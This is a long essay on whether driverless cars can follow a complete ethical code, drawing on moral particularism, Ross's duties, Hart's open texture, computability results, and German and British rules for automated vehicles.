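McDowell is writing about a whole outlook on how to live. A car needs much less than that, but more than the highway code, because what people do on the road is part of the rest of their lives. They may be driving in a funeral procession, for example. But a car that cuts into the procession hurts people's feelings without injuring them, and a code that gave the wrong answer only in cases like this would still be very good.

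### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of *moral particularism*, makes a different argument against principles. He starts from *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against it. Enjoyment is a standard example. If a passenger would enjoy the coast road, that is a reason to take it, but if a passenger would enjoy seeing a cyclist terrified by a close pass, that is no reason to pass closely and arguably makes doing so worse.

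Holism causes more practical trouble with signals. Suppose a car is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming driver, who flashes their headlights. If the driver is slowing down, the flash probably means "go ahead" and is a reason to turn. If the driver is speeding up, it is a warning and a reason to stay put.

A designer can make a reason more stable by revising the feature it rests on, but each revision makes the feature harder for a car to detect. Suppose the designer changes the feature to "the other driver is giving way", which seems to favour turning every time. This fails if the driver slows and flashes in order to cause a crash and claim the insurance. The designer can revise the feature again, to "is *sincerely* giving way", but a camera that can pick up a flash of light can't detect sincerity.

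Some features of an act seem always to count the same way, however closely one examines them. That an act would injure an innocent person surely always counts against it, even when something else outweighs it. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity discusses a "weak" particularism, on which some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. This view is much easier to apply to driving than the strong version, because the fixed considerations would include the ones that matter most.

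Even strong holism would not show that a code is impossible, because a rule can describe a reversal, as in "a flash counts in favour of turning if the oncoming car is slowing, and against if it is not". To rule out a code, a particularist must add that no finite list of such conditions would be enough. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend principles, hold in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007) that the argument from holism to particularism is either unsound or question-begging. They also worry that if context can turn anything into a reason, pain would seem to have no special standing over, say, the colour of someone's shoelaces. Particularists can answer that pain is a *default reason*, one that counts unless something switches it off. McKeever and Ridge doubt that particularists can explain this status without giving up their particularism.

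Berker (2007) makes a more basic objection to particularists, who deny that anyone can state in finite terms when a feature yields a reason, and also that anyone can state how the reasons in a case combine into an overall duty. He argues that denying both leaves them with no coherent notion of a reason. An engineer would take this objection seriously, because nobody could program a quantity with no rule for when it appears or what it does afterwards.

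In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy suggests that the strongest defensible version of particularism allows for some moral principles and denies only that moral thinking depends on having them. On this view, a morally sensitive person would need principles at best as "crutches". That may be true of people but a poor guide to building cars, because a machine without that sensitivity might well need them.

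Other road users might also need the car to have principles. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* describes two predictable people, Gerry, who accepts a set of principles, and Patty, who reliably judges the reasons in each case. Dancy thinks people can rely on Patty perfectly well, and they can if they know her or people like her. A pedestrian who has never encountered a particular company's software has less basis for predicting what it will do, so a published rule such as "this car always stops for someone on a crossing" would help.

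### Duties without a fixed ranking

Less radical opponents of complete codes accept moral principles but deny that anything general settles conflicts between them. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) listed *prima facie duties*, features that would each make an act one's duty if nothing else morally important were involved. His list, which he did not claim was complete, includes keeping promises, making up for wrongs, returning favours, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring anyone.

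Suppose a driverless taxi is taking a passenger to the airport and comes across a motorcyclist lying in the lane after a crash, with no one else around. The taxi could stop with its hazard lights on to shield the rider from traffic, and call for help. But the company has in effect promised the passenger a prompt trip. Ross gives a similar example, in which he would break a trivial appointment to bring relief to accident victims. He adds that a promise still matters when something outweighs it, and that one should make it up to the other person somehow, which here might mean refunding the fare. If the passenger were on the way to a transplant operation instead, it would be much less obvious whether the taxi should stop.

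A cost function would put conflicting duties on one scale. Ross thinks that scale misrepresents promises. In his view, one should keep a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good for one person even if breaking it would produce 1,001 for another, and only a "much greater disparity" would change that. An engineer might add a threshold, so that the car breaks a promise only when doing so produces, say, three times as much good, but Ross would answer that the right threshold differs from case to case. He says that some duties are generally more stringent than others, with not injuring people ahead of helping them, but that beyond this "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down". He compares judging one's overall duty to judging the beauty of a poem, which nobody deduces from a list of its good and bad qualities.

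According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross appears to be a generalist about prima facie duty and a particularist about overall duty. On his view, then, there could be a complete list of what a car should take into account without a complete account of what it should do. But when Ross writes "so far as I can see", he is reporting that he hasn't found a rule, which doesn't prove that none exists. He was also looking for rules covering all of life, including duties such as gratitude and self-improvement that hardly ever arise on the road. Most conflicts in driving set some risk of injury against delay, inconvenience or a breach of traffic law. Finding rules for these is a smaller problem, but the street of parked cars shows that it hasn't been solved.

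### A stop sign on the back of a truck

Rules also depend on words, and Hart argued that general words always have an *open texture*, meaning they apply clearly to familiar cases and unclearly to borderline ones. His example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but don't remove it, because they use general words too.

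A code might let cars cross a solid line to overtake a slow "bicycle". That word could cover an electric scooter, or a pedal-powered bar that carries a dozen tourists at 5 mph, though the bar is as wide as a van and takes far longer to pass than an ordinary bicycle. Engineers can define "bicycle" by width, weight and number of wheels so that the car can always apply the rule. Hart objects that this settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake.

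Hart traces the problem to two human handicaps. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly undecided too. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had chosen quiet over cars but hadn't considered whether to choose quiet over children's toys. McDowell doubts codes for a different reason. He thinks a good judge could see the right answer even though no formula contains it, whereas in Hart's borderline cases the rule has no answer until somebody makes a choice. If a car's default settles such a case, the car or its manufacturer is legislating in a small way.

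A rule can also give the wrong result in a case its words clearly cover. Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist, asked Hart whether his rule against vehicles in the park would stop a group of patriots from mounting a military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), who retells the exchange, explains that Fuller was attacking the idea that the ordinary meaning of a word fixes the clear cases of a rule. The same problem arises in traffic when a road crew drives along with a stop sign lying face-up in the back of its truck. The sign is still a stop sign, but a car behind that keeps stopping for it is applying the rule where it serves no purpose. Designers can fix this by requiring that the sign be upright and stationary, but they have to think about the purpose of the rule to write that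 requirement.

### Counting situations

People often argue that no ethical code can be complete because there are too many possible situations. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 (2²⁰) situations, and thirty allow 1,073,741,824 (2³⁰). Someone who settled one situation per second without stopping would finish the first list in 12 days and the second in 34 years. A fleet that drove four million miles a week and met a new combination every mile would take more than five years to encounter every situation on the second list.

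These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a code doesn't need a separate entry for every situation. The single rule "if someone is on the crossing, stop before it" settles half of the million situations. How long a code has to be depends on how the features interact. If each feature has a fixed weight and the weights add up, 20 features need 20 numbers. If any two features can also affect each other, as speed and the headlight flash do, the code needs 190 more. The designer needs all 1,048,576 only if every combination can matter in its own way, with no pattern to exploit. For 30 features, the figures are 30, another 435, and over a billion. So the argument from numbers works only with something like Dancy's strong holism as a premise. Under the weaker kind of holism, on which reasons reverse in ways that people can describe, the code stays at a manageable length.

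It is harder to know which features to list. Hart says that if the world had only a finite number of features, and people knew them all and every way they could combine, then rules could provide for everything in advance. Nobody has such a list for roads, so a code can cover every combination of the features it lists and still be wrong because it omits one that matters. Suppose the designers never listed "a bystander is directing traffic" as a feature. When the resident waves cars past the fallen tree, the car follows the table's row for a blocked lane and a solid line, and the table has no empty row to show the designers that a feature is missing.

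### What a computer can't work out

Even a correct code would be of little use if the car couldn't compute the answer before it had to act. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) studies how the computation needed for moral decisions grows with the size of the problem. He starts with the example of a salad bar. Ingredients that are delicious separately can be disgusting together, so finding the best salad from 30 ingredients means checking over a billion combinations. Likewise, if the outcome of a plan depends on which actions it combines, the number of plans to compare grows as 2ⁿ for n possible actions, and if the order matters too, it grows as fast as n factorial. With four possible actions, there are 15 plans, or 64 if order matters, which a computer can easily compare, but with 50 there are far too many to compare.

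A car also has to act without seeing everything. Stenseke reports that finding the best policy in a partly hidden world is undecidable if the future is unlimited, so no algorithm can always do it. If the future is limited, an algorithm can, but the problem is "PSPACE-complete", and computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem quickly. From these and similar results, he concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

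The conclusion depends on three idealisations: the machine must find the best plan, it must do so even in the worst case, and the problem can be as large as one likes. A car that plans only eight seconds ahead has a finite problem, but not necessarily a small one. If it chooses among five manoeuvres once a second, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible sequences, and it could check them all. If it chooses ten times a second, there are about 8 × 10⁵⁵, which is too many to check. Planners therefore score only some of the possible paths.

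Settling for an approximation means giving up on the very best plan, but a code can be acceptable without requiring that plan. Stenseke fairly responds that anyone who settles for an approximation has to justify how far from the best is good enough. That is a question about norms rather than computing, much like the choice between 20 and 30 mph. He also grants that an analysis of a self-driving car's moral competence offers little insight unless it starts from what that particular car can do.

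One of the results Stenseke cites favours codes. Lindner and colleagues found that checking whether a plan is permissible under certain duty-based principles takes time proportional to the size of the problem, whereas the utilitarian check, which has to weigh outcomes, is PSPACE-complete. Stenseke points out that this computational advantage presupposes that the machine has classified the situation properly and that the prescribed action suits every situation of that class, two assumptions that Hart and McDowell doubt.

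In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) describe an engineer with a criminal past who has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot should keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. Exactly one choice is right, and the robot has all the information that determines it. Englert and his colleagues prove that no program can make the right choice for every possible piece of switch software.

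The proof uses the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always do this. Then someone could write a contrary program that takes any program's code and uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when run on its own code. The contrary program loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Run on its own code, it would stop exactly when the checker's answer is no, so no such checker exists. Now take any program that may or may not stop. The engineer could write switch software that, for an input n symbols long, runs this program for n steps and misdirects the train only if the program stops within those steps. The software always finishes promptly, but it has a deadly input exactly when the program being tested eventually stops. A robot that never misjudged the engineer could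 therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof requires that the software could be any program, that its inputs could be of any length, and that the robot must never be wrong. It puts no time limit on the robot, which makes the result stronger. A driverless car in traffic meets almost none of these conditions. One can find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps, and a car predicting a cyclist's next eight seconds faces a similarly limited question. The car may still get the answer wrong because it lacks information, but not because of the halting problem. Englert and colleagues offer a road example in which military drones land on suspicious cars, inspect their software and use deadly force if terrorists have tampered with it. The drones would have to judge arbitrary programs, whereas an ordinary car that distrusts the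 vehicle ahead can leave more room. Englert and colleagues say that the undecidable cases may or may not be rare.

Their theorem matters more for certification. No universal tool could examine every possible driving program and tell whether it ever breaks the ethical code. But a manufacturer needs a proof for only one program, which it can write so that a proof is feasible. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Somebody would still have to write the specification, which can be no more complete than the norms that go into it.

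### Exceptions, restrictions and the narrowness of driving

Defenders of codes can accept that no one will ever finish the list of exceptions. A *defeasible rule* holds unless a stronger rule or a recognised exception overrides it, and people live by such rules all the time. Hart writes, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." He gives the example of breaking a promise to visit a friend because someone else is dangerously ill, which does not show that no rule requires people to keep promises.

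He is right about rules, but a car's designers still have to either close the list of exceptions or leave it open. If they close it, the car will apply the rule in every unlisted case, including some where it shouldn't. If they leave it open, the car needs a way to recognise exceptions that nobody wrote down, which is the ability McDowell thought no code could supply. A compromise is to close the list and have the car slow down, stop or ask a remote agent whenever a scene looks unfamiliar. This makes many of the code's errors less harmful, though it doesn't make the code correct. The compromise fails when a scene looks familiar but isn't, as with the unlisted bystander.

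Another reply is to narrow the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive. Excluding a yes-or-no feature, such as snow, darkness or a level crossing, halves the number of possible situations, so excluding 10 of 30 features cuts about a billion situations to about a million. Hart's remark that people can foresee the future better in some fields of conduct than in others supports this approach, since designers can choose a field where they foresee more. But these limits don't restrict what other people do, and most of the difficult cases in these arguments involve other people: the mourners, the fraudster, the motorcyclist and the tourists on their pedal-powered bar. Fencing off the road would keep them out, but it would also confine the car to closed routes, much like a train.

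Driving is nevertheless a much better candidate for a code than life in general. Stenseke notes that "do not harm others" translates easily into avoiding collisions for a vehicle, whereas a robot in a classroom could cause harm in countless ways. Hart thinks fixed rules work best where one feature nearly always dominates the rest, and his examples fit the road well. Few circumstances justify killing someone. It matters a great deal that everyone drives on the same side of the road, but hardly at all which side the law picks. The car can also do little besides steer, change speed and signal, although a wide range of things can happen in front of it.

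How much the gaps in an ethical code matter depends on how one measures coverage. Suppose a code gives acceptable answers in only 1,000 of the 1,048,576 situations that 20 yes-or-no features allow. It covers about 0.1% of the possible situations, but if those 1,000 make up 99.9% of what cars encounter, it looks excellent. At one situation per mile, a fleet driving four million miles a week would still encounter about 4,000 a week that the code handles badly. If the car's default in those cases is to hang back or stop, most will probably delay someone by a few minutes, and a few will leave the car stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a level crossing.

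## What laws and ethics codes cover, and where they are silent

Governments and their advisers have already written norms for driverless cars. These norms can serve as drafts of an ethical code for driving, though none was intended as a complete one. Checking them against the situations a car meets shows roughly which ones they cover.

### The documents and their legal force

Germany began with an ethics commission, which the federal transport ministry (BMVI) appointed in 2016. Its 14 members included engineers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop, and a former constitutional judge chaired it. The commission's report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules. They have no legal force of their own, but in August 2017 the government adopted a plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated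 driving*.

The Bundestag then passed a binding law, the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), better known as the Act on Autonomous Driving. It lets Level 4 cars use public roads inside operating areas that an authority has approved. A person elsewhere, called the "technical supervisor", must be able to switch off the driving function and approve unusual manoeuvres. An ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), fills in the details, and legislators last amended it in May 2026. The laws remain largely untested. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reported that month in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that Germany had many trial projects but no significant number of Level 4 cars.

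European Union law provides for approving automated driving systems but limits Level 4 cars to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. On ethics, the European Commission has only non-binding expert advice. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) made 20 recommendations to the Commission. One is that the cars should cause no more physical harm to their users, or to the people around them, than conventional driving does. Another is that someone should work out when a car may break a traffic rule.

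In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles meant to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft with ten principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June 2026. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September as the closing date for comments. The principles guide the minister who decides whether to authorise a car, but they don't instruct its software.

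A UN body has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems that sets nearly the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". It would also require manufacturers to present a structured safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

### A list for a complete code

Public debate about driverless cars has long centred on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander object that such cases rarely occur and that the debate often assumes abilities no car has.

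The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that mundane situations deserve more attention, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view of the pavement. Designers have to decide how the car handles these situations, because it needs a specific speed every time. The same software repeats each choice across a fleet, so the effects add up. Suppose Waymo's cars, which drive four million miles a week, pass one half-hidden crossing per mile. Slowing down enough to lose three seconds at each would add about 3,300 hours of driving a week. It would also prevent some injuries, and somebody has to decide whether that justifies the extra time.

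A complete code therefore has to cover ordinary driving as well as emergencies. The table lists 13 topics, each with a case the code should be able to answer. It shows how the BMVI rules, the Bundestag's Act and its ordinance, and the ten principles in *Automated vehicles* treat each case. "Settles" means the document contains an answer to the case, and "mentions" means it contains a relevant norm but no answer. "Traffic law" means it relies on existing road law, which the car has to obey.

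| Topic | Case | German ethics rules, 2017 | German law, 2021–22 | British draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday risk | What speed to choose past a crossing that a parked van half hides | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions |
| Priority and courtesy | Who goes first when two cars meet at a gap one car wide | Omits | Traffic law | Mentions |
| Justified rule-breaking | Whether to cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree | Omits | Settles (stop and ask) | Traffic law |
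| Orders from police and crews | Whether to obey an officer who waves the car through a red light | Omits | Traffic law | Settles |
| Children and other vulnerable people | How much to slow for a child with a ball on the kerb | Mentions | Traffic law | Mentions |
| Unavoidable harm | Whether to hit one pedestrian or two | Mentions | Mentions | Mentions |
| Duties after a crash | What to do after knocking down a cyclist at night | Omits | Mentions | Traffic law |
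| Animals and property | Whether to hit a dog or a parked car | Settles (in the commentary) | Mentions | Omits |
| Duties to passengers | What to do if a passenger has chest pains | Omits | Mentions | Omits |
| Acting under uncertainty | Whether to brake hard for a shape that is probably a bag but might be a child | Omits | Mentions | Mentions |
| Local differences | Whether to expect drivers to pull out without waiting for a gap | Omits | Mentions | Mentions |
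| When to stop driving | What to do when fog becomes too thick for the sensors | Mentions | Settles (stop) | Mentions |
| Settling conflicts | How long to hold up a bus to give a cyclist room | Mentions | Mentions | Omits |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, but only four of the 39 are "settles", and in two of those the answer is to stop.

Traffic law gives a driverless car only partial guidance. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that road law relies on drivers' discretion, with phrases such as "reasonable consideration", and that police and prosecutors use discretion too. Most small breaches go unpunished, often because nobody saw them, but a driverless car records its own speed and so leaves evidence whenever it speeds. Even when the law is precise, a driverless car may not follow it. In America, some have passed stopped school buses despite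 the duty to stop.

### Everyday driving

The British and UN standard is a catch-all duty much like "due care", so it does not specify the car's exact speed or distance. Britain's law commissions had considered two alternatives: a car as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or one safer overall than the average driver. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. In later workshops, members of the public found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

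The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems. It would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This would be easier to picture, but an assessor would still have to judge whether such a driver would leave a particular gap.

The British government considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Cars are authorised before they have driven much in Britain, so there would be too little data to show that they had met the target. The draft instead describes behaviour that assessors can test, for example that a car should "maintain safe margins" and adapt to road and weather conditions. It doesn't specify how fast a car should approach a half-hidden crossing.

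German law is sometimes more exact. The ordinance requires a car to predict how others will move, assuming that a moving vehicle can't brake harder than 10 metres per second squared. If two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the one behind takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 9.4 metres to be sure of stopping in time. Had the ordinance assumed a maximum of 8 for the car in front, about 7 metres would have been enough. By choosing a cautious figure for braking, the ministry also set a norm for how much distance a car should keep.

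Courtesy is harder to put into numbers. Under the British draft, cars should be predictable and considerate, but if two considerate cars meet at a gap one car wide, each could wait for the other. Human drivers solve this by flashing their headlights or waving. A code for driverless cars would need a convention that both the cars and people understand.

Even a large gain in safety can be unfair. Menon and Alexander cite an estimate that introducing driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers could save 500,000 more lives over 50 years than waiting would. They warn that this total doesn't show who gets hurt. If driverless cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 70 but pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30, the change would violate the British draft, which rules out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. It would also go against the European recommendation.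 Neither document contains a rule for how a car should divide risk on a particular street.

According to the British draft, when officials compare a car with human drivers or use data from them, those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This is sensible for deciding how the car should behave, but to predict what others will do, the car also needs data on drivers who are drunk, distracted or breaking the law.

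### Speeding and mounting the pavement

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane beside a solid line. Under German law, a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must stop in the safest place it can find, with its hazard lights on. It can then propose a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor, who may approve it if the car's data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic.

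Under the Act, a person thus does the explicit reasoning about what the car ought to do. This works when the obstacle is a tree, but it is too slow when a child runs into the road. It also depends on a radio link, and the car must stop if the link fails.

The British draft requires cars to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, and lists no exceptions. The Automated Vehicles Act is a little looser, since it counts a car as driving legally if its risk of committing an infraction is acceptably low. The Act therefore tolerates some breaches, but it doesn't distinguish justified ones from mistakes.

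Reed and colleagues examine two possible exceptions, speeding and mounting the pavement. They draw mainly on a consultation by the law commissions that received 178 responses from manufacturers, police forces, charities and others. Because the respondents chose to take part, the figures show which arguments people find plausible but don't measure public opinion.

Some respondents would never let a driverless car speed. They argued that any tolerance would become the real limit, and that human drivers got one only because old speedometers were inaccurate and people's attention lapses. Others wanted exceptions for finishing an overtake, slowing smoothly where the limit drops, or keeping up with traffic. One suggestion was to cap time above the limit at five or ten seconds.

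Overtaking is the best case for an exception to the speed limit. Suppose a car on a road with a 60 mph limit is passing a lorry doing 50 and has to gain 40 metres on it. This takes about nine seconds at 60 mph but only four and a half at 70, so speeding halves the time the car spends in the wrong lane. It also gives the car 36% more kinetic energy if it hits something. Opponents answered that a car that needs to speed should never have started to overtake, or should drop back. They are right about when to start overtaking, but an oncoming car can still appear from a side road when the overtaking car is already alongside the lorry.

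British law forbids driving on the pavement but gives drivers a defence if they did so to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. Most respondents would let a driverless car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would also allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, although the Highway Code advises against this, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving in a narrow street. A minority would never allow it, because they worried about pedestrians who might not be able to get out of the way, such as small children or blind people.

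A designer could turn the majority's view into a rule that the car may mount the kerb only to avoid a collision, at low speed and when the pavement is clear. Reed and colleagues doubt such rules can go far enough, because the car still has to judge whether it faces an emergency. They also mention a subtler requirement, that the car shouldn't drive in a way that people on the pavement would find threatening, since someone sitting outside a café might be terrified even when in no danger.

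### Ethical goal functions

Reed and colleagues propose an *ethical goal function* instead of more rules. People would define this formula, and legislators would enact it. It would score how good or bad each of a car's possible actions is, and the car would choose the action with the highest score. It resembles a cost function, except that elected politicians would be accountable for its contents.

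Suppose a legislature decided that preventing one minor injury was worth 200 hours of delay. Slowing down at the half-hidden crossing delays the car by three seconds. Since 200 hours is 720,000 seconds, the car should slow down if doing so lowers the chance of a minor injury by more than one in 240,000. The car could also use this formula to help decide whether to exceed a speed limit or mount a kerb.

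Reed and colleagues propose testing functions in simulation and consulting the public before a legislature adopts one. Countries could choose different functions, and a car would switch between them at the border. Manufacturers could still give their cars a sporty or gentle style within the function's limits. Owners couldn't change the function, and Reed and colleagues oppose an "ethical knob" that would let passengers rank their own safety above other people's.

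They think a function is necessary partly because, in their judgement, a car can't learn values from examples and apply them to new situations. That judgement was about the systems of 2021, and tests of newer systems are relevant to it. Even if a car could learn values, the public might want a say in which ones.

A code that uses a function to score every option always gives an answer, but the answer can be wrong, because the function can omit a feature that matters, just as a list of rules can. Someone also has to set the function's weights, which is at least as hard as ranking rules because it requires deciding how much each feature matters, not just their order.

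Reed and colleagues accept that some people will disagree with any given function. They compare such a function to legislation, which citizens can accept as legitimate without agreeing with every clause. The comparison is fair, but legislators seldom have to publish how many hours of delay they would accept to prevent one injury. They may prefer vague standards because these hide that trade-off.

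A car that recalculates whether to obey each speed limit is also harder for other people to predict than one that always obeys. Reed and colleagues themselves cite a study in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped at junctions. A function could include a penalty for surprising other road users, but its designers would then have to estimate what surprises those people.

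Not everyone would accept adding all harms into one sum, either. Reed and colleagues reply that, under a framework they call "augmented utilitarianism", their function could depend on who acts, how they act and how observers see it, as well as on outcomes. For example, it could penalise steering into a bystander more than failing to avoid someone who steps out. That makes the proposal more acceptable to critics of utilitarianism, but with enough such terms the function would be as long as the code it was supposed to replace.

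### Harm that nobody can avoid

The German ethics rules are most specific about unavoidable harm. A car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. It may not choose between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition. It also may not "offset" victims against one another, although programming that reduces the overall number of injuries "may be justifiable".

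The commission knew that putting people before property could go wrong. If a car avoids a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker, the spilled oil might injure many others, and a crash might knock out a city's power supply. The commission adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would work in most cases, while no car could yet follow a better one. This is a sensible way to write a code, but it accepts from the start that the rule will sometimes be wrong.

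The commission's position on whether the number of people harmed should matter is less clear. It compares programming a car to vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people who can't be identified in advance. Suppose one braking strategy would lead to three deaths a year in a city and another to two. The second could be in everybody's interest, as long as it reduces the risk to every road user equally. In an emergency, though, the commission forbids sacrificing one person to save several. It couldn't agree on what the car should do if all of them were already in danger, and recommended further study.

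The commission's rules also leave unclear what a car may do to its own passengers. The commission discusses a car on a hillside road that must either drive over the cliff or risk killing children playing ahead. Under its rules, people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't, which seems to favour the children. But the commission also says that nobody has a duty to give up their own life, and that protecting oneself doesn't automatically come second. It doubts that any programmer should settle the case in advance.

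Germany's 2021 Act on autonomous driving requires a car to give human life the highest priority and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, note that it doesn't define those characteristics. Lütge was a member of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving. If a car must hit either a jaywalker or a pedestrian who is obeying the law, it is unclear whether obeying the law counts as a personal characteristic. The Act also doesn't settle whether a car may consider how many people it would hit. Kriebitz and colleagues think public institutions should answer these questions because companies lack the legitimacy.

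The British draft has no comparable rules. When a safety risk occurs, the car should "seek to minimise the potential for harm", which on a plain reading favours hitting one pedestrian rather than two.

In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes and colleagues offer a way to handle many emergencies without comparing victims. They start from the duty of care that road users already owe one another. In ordinary driving, the car follows the traffic code. If another person's mistake creates an emergency, the car may depart from the code to avoid a collision, but it may not violate its duty of care to a third person.

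If two pedestrians step out in front of a car, the car may cross the solid line to avoid them when the opposite lane is empty. If a motorcyclist is coming the other way, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it might hit two people instead of one. This principle does not require assigning values to lives, and it protects people who have done nothing wrong.

It gives less guidance when nobody else made a mistake, for example if the car's brakes fail and it must hit one of several people, all of whom it owes the same care. A four-year-old who runs into the road is also a difficult case, because the child created the emergency but isn't responsible for it, and many people would want the car to take more risks for a child than for a careless adult.

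### Stopping, passengers and the minutes after a crash

German law requires a car that reaches its limits to stop, by default, in "the safest possible place", but choosing that place still takes judgement. In thick fog on a motorway, a car that stops in its lane might get hit from behind, while one that crawls to the next exit has to drive in conditions it wasn't designed for. Under the British draft, cars need only have "appropriate strategies" for such moments.

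By approving operating areas, the authorities reduce how often a car meets these problems. They check whether the car can handle the roads and whether it would add significantly to the normal local risk. But the ordinance requires them to disregard unforeseeable circumstances, such as those caused by natural disasters, and this is where a code is most likely to have gaps.

The Bundestag amended its bill so that passengers, as well as the supervisor, could deactivate the driving function. But a passenger with chest pains who did this could be left on a hard shoulder when the car might have gone to a hospital instead. The British government considered including passengers' wellbeing in its principles but left it, along with seat belts, to other regulations.

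The German Act gives people injured in a crash a right to obtain the car's recorded data from its keeper when they need it for a legal claim. In the first minute after the crash, the car has to decide whether to move out of the traffic, and moving could drag someone trapped underneath. An ordinary driver would get out and look, but none of the 20 German rules or ten British principles covers what a car should do when nobody aboard can get out and check.

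Under the British draft, cars should respond safely to instructions from emergency services and other "authorised officials". This covers an officer who waves a car through a red light but not a resident who waves traffic past a fallen tree, though the resident's advice may be just as good. A code could treat the officer's wave as an order and the resident's as information about the road, so the car could use the resident's advice without having to obey it.

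### Documenting ethical choices

Laws and ethics codes leave so much open that manufacturers make many of the choices themselves. Menon and Alexander propose that manufacturers record these choices in an *ethics assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a car's design follows a stated ethical principle. Engineers already use similar arguments, called safety cases, to show that a system is safe enough.

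The professional conduct of a car's developers (*engineering ethics*) is distinct from the ethical choices built into the car's behaviour (*implemented ethics*). Honest and careful engineers could still build a car that puts cyclists at unfair risk, perhaps because nobody asked how it distributed risk.

One example is a car driving between a small car on its left and a truck on its right. Keeping closer to the small car makes its own passengers safer, because a collision with the truck would be worse for them. Keeping closer to the truck reduces the danger to other people, because the truck protects its driver better than the small car does. An ordinary safety case could approve either position. An ethics assurance case would first state a principle, for example that the car may not make its passengers safer by endangering others. It would then describe how that principle trades one group's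 risk against another's, turn this into a requirement for the car's position in its lane, and give test evidence that the car meets it.

Menon and Alexander don't recommend particular principles, although they assume that any design will respect human rights law. A company could therefore produce an excellent case for a car that protects its occupants at other people's expense. Regulators and the public could at least see what the company had chosen and object, which is difficult when the choice exists only as a weight in a cost function.

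The method also can't reveal a topic that nobody thought to include. A regulator could partly fix this by supplying the topics and requiring an entry for each, so that a manufacturer with no policy on sick passengers would have to leave a visible blank. The UN draft already calls for a safety case, where these entries would fit naturally.

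## Attempts to write traffic rules as formal logic

An assessor must be able to test each entry in a safety case, and "maintain safe margins" is too vague to test. Researchers have therefore tried to rewrite driving norms as mathematics or formal logic, so that a computer can check whether a car follows them. Some were already doing this in 1991, to help lawyers and to teach traffic law. The more recent work on driverless cars is also a practical test of the philosophers' doubts about codes, because anyone who writes a formula has to decide what the original wording left open.

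### A safe gap with a proof

The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They estimated that showing a car causes no more than one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

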